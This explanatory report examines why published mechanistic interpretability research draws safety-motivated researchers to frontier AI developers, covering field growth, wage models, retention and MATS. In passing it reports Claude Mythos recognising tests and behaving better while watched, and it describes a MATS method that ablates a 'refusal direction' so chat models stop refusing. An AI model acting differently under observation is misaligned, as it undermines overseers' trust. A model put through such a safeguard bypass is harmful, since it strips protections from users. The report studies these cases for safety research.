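# Mechanistic interpretability as a recruiting draw for frontier AI developers

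## What interpretability research is, and who employs the people who do it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A few people started the field in the late 2010s by studying networks that recognise images, and hundreds of researchers now contribute to it. Many work for frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general AI models. These companies publish a good deal of their interpretability research, and it attracts safety-motivated researchers, who choose their work largely to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some of them later take jobs at the companies whose papers they read. People who care about AI safety disagree about whether that is good.

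### What the research tries to do

Engineers train a language model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a very large mathematical function, feed it text, and let an automatic procedure adjust its billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. When a user types a prompt, the model combines the prompt with the parameters through simple arithmetic, layer after layer. Each layer produces another list of numbers, called activations, which are the model's intermediate results.

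Researchers can look at every one of these numbers, but they don't know what the numbers mean, as Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Nanda compares the job to biology because training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that no one designed, and nothing in the process favours structure that people can understand. In its job advertisement *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic describes the aim in terms closer to computer science. Its team wants to find out how parameters "map to meaningful algorithms", much as an engineer might reverse-engineer a program without the source code.

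The Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic published in 2026, gives an idea of what a result looks like. Take a layer somewhere in the middle of a model, and a word, say "France". Researchers calculate how much a tiny change in each activation at that layer would raise or lower the model's score for "France" as an output. (A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change.) On a single prompt the answer depends too much on the topic at hand, so they average over many prompts. If *h* is the list of activations and *s* the score for "France", they compute

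*v* = the average of ∂*s*/∂*h* over many prompts

and *v* is then a direction in the space of activations that pushes the model towards "France". When the activations on some new prompt point strongly in that direction, the researchers have a sign that the concept is in play, even if the word itself never appears.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that surveyed the field's methods in 2026, describes how Anthropic tested this on its model Claude. In one example, researchers asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The word "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer (the euro), but the lens detected it at the intermediate layers. The researchers then replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, and Claude gave the answer for China. The swap is the more informative half of the experiment, because replacing a pattern that merely accompanied the concept would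 not have changed the answer.

The method is far from a full account of the model. It finds what a model is disposed to say, and a model can process information about France without any tendency to output the word. The averages are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to positions in the text that corrupt the average, and got more reliable readings by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each, and mostly discarding the clusters that read poorly. (Kola Ayonrinde led that project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a training programme that the company runs.)

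### Where it sits among other kinds of AI work

Capabilities work aims mainly to make AI systems more able, through pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) or product development. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that others have trained. The two kinds of work differ in purpose but overlap in their effects, and people in the field are fairly open about this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get round a model's safeguards. He also points out that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings. Solving that problem would make models safer to use and also open up a market for them.

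Nanda went further, telling 80,000 Hours that safety work with no path to making models more useful is probably bad safety work, with an exception for evaluations. He reasoned that safety research aims at models that do what people want, which customers want too. He proposes judging a project by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. This test is reasonable, but it relies on judgement, and a company's organisation chart can't show whether a project passes. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) announced a working group on model designs that would be easier to interpret, and the group was part of both the interpretability team and the pretraining team.

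The line between interpretability and other safety research is easier to draw, because most of the other research never opens the network up:

- Evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute specialise in this, and Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests models for the same sort of reason.
- Alignment and oversight researchers try to shape a model's behaviour and to catch what goes wrong. On the page Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company describes training methods and data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, along with the safety structures that staff build around the models.
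- Governance researchers study the laws, standards and institutions that constrain developers, and may have no reason to touch a model at all.

In practice, interpretability is often a tool for the others. Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos was behaving suspiciously well in tests that tempted it to cheat, and wondered whether it recognised them as tests. According to Astral Codex Ten, they built a probe, a simple statistical detector that reads activations, and it registered test recognition 8 to 17% of the time. When they suppressed the corresponding activations, some kinds of bad behaviour, such as going along with harmful instructions, became modestly more common. Evaluators who watched only the outputs could have missed this, but nobody knew how much of the recognition the suppression had removed.

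### From a handful of researchers to hundreds

For its first few years, the field consisted more or less of Chris Olah and his collaborators. An undated slide deck, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the chronology. Olah explored ways to visualise neural networks as an intern at Google Brain in 2014. In 2016 he co-founded *Distill*, an online journal, and wrote a paper on AI safety problems with Dario Amodei, who would later run Anthropic. He joined OpenAI in 2018, when, according to the deck, mechanistic interpretability proper began. Nick Cammarata led most of the group's work on image networks, and Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Chelsea Voss also took part. The group published this work in *Distill* as the "Circuits" thread between March 2020 and April 2021.

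The early papers reported neurons that detect curves, among other findings. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that they also reported a puzzling neuron that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of the field's later effort went into tools for separating these concepts, above all the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list in which few entries are active at once. Cammarata now thinks the field misread that early evidence, and some newer work also suggests this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Quite basic questions are therefore still open to a newcomer.

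In 2021 Olah moved to Anthropic, then a new company, and *Distill* went on indefinite hiatus. Anthropic's interpretability group switched from studying image networks to studying language models, and that December it began publishing on its own website, *Transformer Circuits*. Nanda, who had just tried three internships at different AI safety groups and not much enjoyed any of them, got an offer from Olah and became roughly the fourth member of the team. Carter eventually joined Anthropic too. Anthropic's job advertisement still lists the *Distill* papers as the work its research builds on.

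The team hired 10 people in 2023 and had 17 members by April 2024, when Anthropic guessed that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. If that guess was about right, Anthropic employed about a third of the world's full-time mechanistic interpretability researchers. By July 2025, Nanda put the team at 25 or more. Not all of its recruits come from safety research. Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic* reported on a post in which Olah sought about ten experienced infrastructure engineers and did not ask for a background in interpretability.

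Nanda had by then moved to Google DeepMind. He joined as an individual researcher and took over the mechanistic interpretability team when its head stepped down a few months later. DeepMind has at least one other interpretability team, under Been Kim. Arthur Conmy, whom Nanda had mentored through MATS (an independent fellowship that pairs newcomers with safety researchers), runs a group that builds interpretability tools for use in DeepMind's products. Eight people signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post by Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues about the DeepMind team's change of strategy, which suggests the team had at least about eight members. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, had been at the non-profit Apollo Research at the start of 2025 and had co-led a long survey of the field there.

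*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), gives a fair picture of how far the work had spread beyond Olah's circle. It was written by researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

OpenAI is unusual in that it housed the field's first real team, lost Olah to Anthropic, and has lately looked outside for this expertise. In the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that Anthropic has backed, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The same outlet's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research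 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards on site.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the widest count of people working on interpretability. It assigns each organisation one research category and an estimated full-time headcount. The organisations under interpretability come to about 120 people: 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire, 15 at Transluce (another of OpenAI's four assessors), 12 in David Bau's group at Northeastern, and the rest in smaller outfits. By the author's own account, the headcounts are intuitive guesses made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles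 and published output. The one-category rule also overcounts by treating all of Anthropic's safety staff as interpretability researchers, and undercounts by leaving out DeepMind's interpretability teams. The 80,000 Hours figure of potentially "hundreds of people" presumably includes students and part-time contributors as well. The field seems to have grown from a handful of people to the low hundreds in about five years.

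In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives two reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Real incidents of misbehaviour have also created demand for people who can investigate what happened inside the model.

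### Two worries

The growth of the field has prompted two worries, which are easy to run together.

One worry, the allocation worry, is about topics. Interpretability may be so appealing that it keeps drawing in safety researchers long after adding more of them makes much difference, while evaluations, oversight and governance are short of people. This worry has some force because the workforce is small. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety, so a few dozen of them choosing differently would be a noticeable change.

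The other worry, which this report calls the employer worry, is that someone who joins a frontier developer to do interpretability may help with the developer's main output, more capable AI. They could do so by drifting into capabilities work, for example, or by making the company look more responsible than it is.

Either could be true without the other. If every interpretability researcher worked in a university group like Bau's, there might still be far too many of them, but the worry about employers would not arise. And safety-motivated researchers could still be joining frontier developers to do other work even if interpretability had exactly the right number of people. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a grant-maker, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design Claude's character.

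Interpretability work also does not reliably lead to a job at a frontier company, at least among the people Nanda has taught. He mentored about 50 people over four years, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours counted seven of them at frontier companies and several more in government or regulatory roles. This is only one mentor's record, and some of the 50 were presumably too early in their careers to have settled into a job.

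The worries also call for different remedies. If a researcher moves from Anthropic's interpretability team to its alignment team, that helps with the allocation worry but not the employer worry. If the same researcher leaves Anthropic to do interpretability in Bau's group, that helps only with the employer worry. The two worries need different evidence as well. To judge the allocation worry, one has to compare what an extra person adds in interpretability with what they would add in, for example, evaluations. How serious the employer worry is depends on who the company would have hired instead and what the person would have done somewhere else.

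## Why published interpretability work attracts applicants

Both worries depend on interpretability drawing people to the field, and often to the companies that publish it. Readers seem to come across a striking result, find that they can follow it, try a small project, and learn along the way which companies do the best work. By the time they look at a job advertisement, they may have spent weeks on work similar to the job. The evidence comes mostly from people who entered the field this way or who teach newcomers, so it is more useful for explaining the appeal than for measuring it.

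### From reading a paper to trying a project

Some interpretability results are widely known. Anthropic found a pattern inside Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, which made the model talk obsessively about the bridge. When Nanda mentioned this to 80,000 Hours, he assumed many listeners had already seen it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, says the project of interpreting AI models has generated "enormous hype".

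Other results appeal because the explanation is so complete. Nanda trained a tiny network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. The network memorised its training examples and then, after a long stretch in which little seemed to change, abruptly started getting new sums right. Nanda worked out from its parameters that it was treating numbers as rotations around a circle. Each number *a* becomes an angle, 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*, and the network adds two angles *x* and *y* with identities that many people meet at school, such as

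cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the rotation gives the remainder without a separate step. Nanda then deleted everything in the network that shouldn't matter if this explanation was right, and found that the network could perform even better without those parts.

Someone with a year or two of university mathematics can follow all of that. Nanda has recommended problems of this type to people with no experience, in a talk he described as partly an advertisement for his list of 200 open problems. He also admitted feeling some pressure in such talks to make the field look tidier and more hopeful than it is, so newcomers are likely to see the cleanest results first.

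Interpretability projects tend to be well scoped, and the researcher often finds out quickly whether an idea has failed. Much other safety research is harder for a beginner to start. Someone who wants to know whether people could supervise an AI system far more capable than themselves can't quickly run a decisive experiment, and may not know what would count as success. Interpretability also seems less strange to academics, because a physicist or neuroscientist can take it up without having thought much about AI takeover.

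An exercise that Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, sets for beginners gives a feel for the work. The learner asks a chatbot to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, and records the activations at a middle layer. Then they compute

*v* = average activations on the happy prompts − average activations on the sad prompts

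and add *v* to the model's activations while it writes something new. Another model rates how happy the new text sounds, and the score should go up. With basic Python and some free software, the learner has made a crude relative of the Golden Gate Bridge model.

In his guide, Nanda allows at most a month for the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. He wants learners to produce a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Near the top of the guide, he invites readers to apply to his stream at MATS, the group of fellows he mentors there. Many applicants new to the field try it out with a small weekend project.

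Not everyone who enjoys the work goes on to apply. One reader commented on the guide that they had been studying the subject since finding one of Nanda's videos and would continue because it was fun. They said they probably wouldn't apply because they were busy with their children.

Another reader asked how long to spend choosing a line of research before committing to one. Nanda replied that trying the basics is one of the best ways to explore, but that it helps less for people who mainly want to work out how the research would do good, rather than whether it suits them. This exception is significant because someone who spends an enjoyable weekend on interpretability learns that they like it, but very little about whether they are needed more there than in evaluations or governance.

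Part of the appeal is also self-interest. People who do interpretability research learn engineering skills that well-paid jobs elsewhere in AI require, and some people in the field think many newcomers choose it partly for this reason. It could also be that people who already have those skills choose the branch of safety research that uses them.

### Nanda's own route

Nanda's career only partly fits this account. He first read about AI safety at about 14, after a Harry Potter fan fiction led him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. He found the arguments reasonable but did nothing about them for years. At university he took internships in quantitative finance, which he liked. The safety research he had come across, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on logical induction, was highly mathematical, and he couldn't see how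 it was useful.

A careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people doing more practical research. They struck him as sane people with a "legible, high status job", and their research made sense to him. When he finished his degree he had an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm, but he took a gap year to do the three safety internships instead. He didn't take to the research areas, and the pandemic made things worse, but he came away convinced that the problem was real and that he could do something useful about it. Then came Olah's offer, and interpretability "clicked" for him as the other areas had not.

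Nanda already cared about AI safety before he took up interpretability, but interpretability may well have kept him in the field. He told 80,000 Hours that he doubted he could do work he didn't enjoy day after day, and he had a good alternative in finance. He gives most of the credit to conversations and a lucky job offer, and none to any particular paper. Published work may matter more for people who came later, when tutorials, training programmes and a much larger literature were available.

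This account also comes from someone for whom things worked out. People who tried interpretability and found it dull are much less likely to talk about it on a podcast.

### What the companies tell applicants

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei addresses prospective researchers directly. He calls this an "ideal time to join the field", because recent work on how concepts combine inside a model has opened up many directions for research. He tells academics and independent researchers that the subject resembles basic science and that they can study many parts of it without enormous computing resources. He singles out neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains and could apply some of the conclusions to their own field. He also mentions that Anthropic's interpretability team has openings for research scientists and research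 engineers.

Amodei gives readers two different reasons to join. One is that interpretability is in a race with models' growing intelligence, and Anthropic wants it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The other is that the science is good and the data are plentiful, which would appeal just as much to someone with no particular fear of AI. The essay isn't purely a recruiting text, because Amodei also urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and wants many more researchers to work on it outside companies. Readers who do want to work at Anthropic may already know the team's work, such as the *Distill* papers listed in its advertisement for a research manager.

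Google DeepMind took a drier tone when it recruited for Conmy's applied interpretability team. It told applicants that they would split their time about equally between new research and putting existing methods into practice. They would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD, and at first the team would be just Conmy and the new recruit. The work could be messy and frustrating, with some tedious engineering, and they might not be able to publish parts that involved details of Gemini, the company's main model. If an interpretability technique couldn't beat something as simple as rewording the model's instructions, the team would move on to another problem. The company advised people with strong research ideas of their own to look elsewhere.

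In return, it offered safety work. Conmy, Nanda and Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team, would choose projects for their value in making very advanced AI safe, not for commercial reasons. An applicant can't easily check that from outside. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when getting a technique into a product, he finds it very helpful to have allies elsewhere in the company, even if what they want from the technique has little to do with safety. The two accounts are compatible, because the leaders could choose a project for safety reasons and then look for commercial allies. But an applicant judging how much of their week would go on safety would want to hear both.

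Nanda's interview also shows how much the job differs from the weekend project. Making Gemini fixate on a concept would in principle need only a tiny fraction of the computing the model already uses, but the team would have to change heavily optimised code that many other people rely on, and some of them would object.

### The value of the attraction in wages

Economists have a simple way to describe jobs that people want for reasons other than money. A person accepts an offer if

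*w* + *b*·*s* ≥ *w*₀

Here *w* is the pay on offer and *w*₀ is what the person could earn elsewhere. The safety content they perceive in the job is *s*, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else), and *b* is how much money a job with *s* = 1 would be worth to them beyond its pay. The lowest pay they would accept is therefore *w*₀ − *b*·*s*.

A hypothetical researcher could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere and has a *b* of $200,000. They will accept as little as $500,000 − $160,000 = $340,000 if they believe that *s* is 0.8, but will want at least $500,000 − $40,000 = $460,000 if they believe that it is 0.2. If *s* is actually 0.2 and they believe it is 0.8, their mistake saves the employer up to $120,000 a year, whether or not the employer encouraged it.

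To save the full $120,000, though, the company would have to know what the researcher believed and lower its offer to match. If it pays everyone in the role $450,000, the researcher's mistake doesn't change the salary, but the company gains a recruit who would otherwise have said no. The researcher gets $450,000 plus $40,000 worth of safety content, $10,000 less than the outside offer was worth to them. At any salary above $460,000, they would have accepted without the mistake.

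Frontier developers pay well, so the more realistic choice may be between two of them. If the first company offers pay *w* and safety content *s*, the second offers *w*′ and *s*′, and *b* is the weight the researcher gives to safety content, the researcher picks the first when *w* + *b*·*s* is greater than *w*′ + *b*·*s*′. A strong record of published interpretability work helps the first company only if it makes *s* look higher than *s*′. If both companies seem equally serious about safety, the safety terms cancel and the researcher picks the one that pays more.

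The model also leaves out everything else that people like about interpretability, such as the puzzles, the colleagues and the chance to publish. If the money value of these is *e*, the condition becomes *w* + *b*·*s* + *e* ≥ *w*₀. Someone who takes a $60,000 pay cut might be doing it for safety or for enjoyable work, and we can't tell which from the size of the cut. The distinction matters for the employer worry because a new recruit knows within weeks whether the work is fun, but may take years to see how much it does for safety.

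Real refusals are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei was proud of staff who had turned down $100 million from Meta. If safety alone explained such a refusal, *b*·*s* would have to be tens of millions of dollars. But Anthropic's staff may also expect their shares to be worth a great deal. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former DeepMind employees said that pre-IPO stock in Anthropic and OpenAI was one of the things drawing people away. The expected value of those shares belongs in *w*, and outsiders can only guess at it.

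### Evidence from other kinds of work

One of the closer parallels is the job market for postdoctoral biologists. Many get several offers before accepting one, and the offers differ in salary and in how much the employer lets them act as scientists. Research from 2004 found that offers that gave them more room to do so tended to pay less, even among jobs outside universities. The trade-off appears only when comparing offers made to the same person, probably because more able scientists get offers that are better in both respects.

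People also differ a great deal in what they would give up. Roach and Sauermann, in *The Price of Silence*, surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry research jobs that either allowed or restricted publishing. The extra pay the scientists wanted in return for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. If *b* varies as much among AI researchers, the average matters less than it might seem, because a company with a reputation for safety can fill its posts with people who have a high *b*.

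Those scientists were answering survey questions. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, observed real decisions by workers who didn't know they were part of an experiment. Burbano recruited for short jobs on two online marketplaces and randomly chose which workers would learn about the employer's social responsibility. The first employer was a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tasks that take a few minutes. On average, the information only slightly lowered the pay workers would accept, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they otherwise demanded. The second employer was a real start-up on Elance, a freelance marketplace. Workers who learned about its social responsibility asked for 44% less for the same job.

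Survey answers from Burbano's first experiment suggested that workers responded to the message more because they took it as a sign of a trustworthy employer who would treat them fairly than because it gave them a chance to feel good about themselves. Published safety research could attract applicants the same way. Someone with no interest in AI risk might still prefer a company that seems careful and honest, and would then accept lower pay even though their *b* was zero.

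Burbano distinguishes between meaning that comes from the work itself and meaning that comes from the workplace. An interpretability researcher may get both, while an engineer on a product team at the same company gets only the second. The company's papers might still have helped attract that engineer.

These savings may come with drawbacks for employers. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a field experiment with more than 3,000 workers, found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the firm introduced a social responsibility programme. The researchers suspected moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good then allow themselves to behave worse.

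I expect the direction of the effect to hold for AI researchers, but these studies give little idea of its size. Burbano puts the average effective wage on Mechanical Turk at $4.80 an hour and the typical Elance job in the hundreds of dollars. Giving up 44% of a few hundred dollars once is very different from giving up 44% of a large salary every year. The online workers also knew almost nothing about the employer beyond what it told them, whereas someone applying to Anthropic can read years of papers and talk to people who work there, which should make applicants harder to mislead about *s*, at least for interpretability jobs. Nobody in these studies had to choose between interpretability and another kind of safety research.

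### Retention and moves between AI companies

The most widely quoted figures on how well AI companies attract and keep people come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with about $3 billion under management. It invests in AI companies and promotes its job-market data as one of its advantages as an investor, so it has some reason to publish striking numbers. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many recruits were still at each company after two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan reports newer data from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

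| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

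The four companies differ in far too many ways for their retention figures to be much evidence of interpretability's effect, even though Anthropic and DeepMind have well-known interpretability teams and OpenAI lost Olah. The Meta figure also covers the whole company, not just its AI staff. Interpretability researchers are such a small part of these workforces that Anthropic's overall retention would barely have changed if its whole interpretability team had left. If interpretability did raise retention there, it must have done so mainly by making other employees want to stay.

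The ratios partly reflect size and growth. Suppose one company has 5,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of the engineers at each move to the other every year. Then 100 people leave the larger company for the smaller one and 10 go the other way, a ratio of 10 to 1 even though the companies are equally attractive. SignalFire notes that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team made movement towards Anthropic more likely.

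Growth does something similar to the arrivals column. If a company's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *d* leaves, the company has to hire *g* + *d*, so

arrivals per departure = (*g* + *d*)/*d* = 1 + *g*/*d*

If every company lost 10% of these staff each year (another invented figure), Anthropic's growth alone would give it a ratio of about 16 and DeepMind's about 4. A company that people want to join can grow faster, but it also needs the money to hire them.

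SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, an absence of "title politics" and Claude's popularity among developers. It doesn't list interpretability among the reasons. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), a recruiting head at Anthropic puts the company's mission first. He adds that every candidate has a culture interview, and that Anthropic will turn away very strong people who don't share its values. In the wage model, Anthropic is selecting for a high *b*, which should raise its acceptance rate whatever it publishes.

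In the same article, that acceptance rate is 88% for technical jobs and 95% for jobs in sales and related areas. Sales staff presumably care less about sparse autoencoders than engineers do, so interpretability can't be the main reason people accept Anthropic's offers. It might still have influenced who applied, which acceptance rates don't measure.

Open-source software is a useful comparison to published research because companies give both away. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that companies active in open source attracted stronger engineers but didn't keep them any longer. Across a little over 20 companies, the correlation between open-source activity and retention was −0.27. With so few companies, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that there's no sign of a benefit for retention. If published research works the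 same way, it would help with hiring rather than retention.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a natural test of whether publishing attracts people. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. DeepMind's arrivals per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. But over the same period DeepMind reorganised itself around Gemini, morale fell, and rivals offered its staff a lot of money. Of the people who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which relied heavily on cash to recruit.

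Besides publishing papers, frontier developers do a great deal of conventional recruiting. At six developers studied by SignalFire (2026), 9.2% of staff worked in human resources and recruiting, a larger share than at the big technology companies.

A company could test the effect of interpretability much more directly by copying Burbano's design. It could describe its interpretability research to a random half of the visitors to its careers page and compare how many from each half apply and which jobs they apply for. It could also ask new recruits what they had read before applying and what they would have done if the company had turned them down.

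## How training programmes lead from interpretability projects to company jobs

A weekend project shows a newcomer whether they enjoy interpretability, but it gives an employer very little evidence of their ability. Training programmes provide more, because a fellow finishes with a paper and several months' work under an established researcher, who may well work for a company that is hiring. MATS is an independent charity, while the Anthropic Fellows Program serves a single company.

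### One applicant's path through Nanda's stream

Nanda picks fellows for his MATS stream by having applicants do research. In August 2025 he asked them to choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and send him a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit. He strongly recommended using AI models for the work, but warned that he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output.

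Suppose a software engineer who has never done interpretability research applies. In mid-September she hears that she is one of about 32 people in the exploration phase, which is online, paid and five weeks long. She studies part-time for three weeks, reading papers and trying projects that last a few days, then spends two weeks full-time on a research sprint with a partner. Nanda picks about eight people to continue, based largely on the sprints.

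If she is one of the eight, she goes to Berkeley in January for the 12-week research phase. She and a partner write a paper, and Nanda meets them for an hour and a half each week. He thinks his main contribution is "research taste", meaning judgement about which problems to choose and when to abandon one. People develop it slowly because it takes so long to find out whether a choice was good, but an experienced researcher can share their judgement in a short meeting. Fellows often stay on for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, so the process can take well over a year.

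Her background would not be unusual. The 33 people in Nanda's four most recent groups included nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. In the group before hers, five of the eight had done little or no interpretability before.

About three quarters of those in the exploration phase go no further in the stream, though many still benefit. In the previous round, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprints into papers. Some people he rejected at the first stage told him they enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research anyway. The stream therefore probably brings more people into the field than it trains.

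### The paper as a credential

Nanda reports that almost all his recent fellows have published at least one conference paper as joint first author, although many of the 30 or so papers from his stream were still too new to have finished peer review. A paper is useful because a hiring manager at Google DeepMind or a university professor can judge it without having met the applicant. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 group about obstacles to a career in AI safety, more of them named their publication record than anything else.

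One paper from the stream shows why companies take notice. It dealt with how chat models refuse harmful requests. The fellows found a direction as in Nanda's happy and sad exercise, but with harmful and harmless prompts, and scaled it to length one to get *u*. They then removed that direction from the activations *h* as the model ran:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

The product *h*·*u* measures how far the activations point along *u*, so *h*′ has no component along *u*. Models altered in this way largely stopped refusing. The result prompted work at several frontier developers, including a paper from Meta on fixing the weakness. Someone who has written a paper with a result like this may be applying to people who have already used it.

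Nearly everyone who reaches the research phase publishes, so an employer learns little from a fellow having a paper. The employer may learn more from Nanda having chosen the fellow twice, both times after seeing their work. The paper is more informative if it is unusually good, or if the employer has never heard of Nanda.

Of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored by August 2025, seven worked at frontier developers, all in interpretability research. That is a high share for such a small job market. Two others led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in Nanda's winter 2023–24 group, heads the institute's Model Transparency team, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

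### MATS as a whole

Nanda's stream is one of many at MATS, which has had 631 participants since late 2021, up from 446 at the start of 2026. It has grown quickly partly because it moved to three fellowships a year. Participants have produced more than 220 papers. Fellows normally spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on $1,250 a week, with housing or a housing stipend and $2,000 a week for computing. More than 80% are accepted for a further 6 to 12 months. The winter 2027 programme has seven tracks, including empirical research (which covers interpretability), policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

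The mentors for that round come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. MATS chooses mentors first and then selects fellows to suit them, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Applicants for empirical research take standard tests of coding and research taste before applying to particular streams. Mentors then review the applicants, often with their own interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines both sides' rankings.

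In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reports that the programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that applicants in practice need some tangible research to show. The small projects that draw people to interpretability can therefore also get them into MATS.

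Researchers at frontier developers who mentor for MATS can choose people, train them and watch them work before their employers have to decide whether to hire any of them. MATS sees this as an advantage. Its staff have pointed out that senior members of company safety teams can hire people after working with them for up to six and a half months, by which time they know how competent these people are and what they care about.

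Some MATS alumni have gone on to work at Anthropic. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in summer 2023 and wrote a prize-winning paper on steering a language model by adding directions to its activations. Panickssery then joined Anthropic and now mentors fellows for both MATS and Anthropic's own programme. Johannes Treutlein, another of Hubinger's fellows, described MATS as a "matchmaker" between Hubinger and Treutlein. Treutlein began a PhD after the fellowship and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

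Other alumni credit MATS with introducing them to each other. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders have to know and trust one another, and the fellowship let them see each other's work without committing to anything. Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, estimated that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. MATS chose these testimonials for its website, so they are better evidence that the programme can help people in these ways than of how often it does.

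MATS's own placement figures cover more people. They count different groups of alumni, which makes them easy to misread:

| Published | Alumni covered | Share working in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72 survey respondents from the first four programmes | 78% |
| June 2026 | Those who finished before 2025 | 80% |
| Autumn 2026 | Those who finished before 2026 | 75% |

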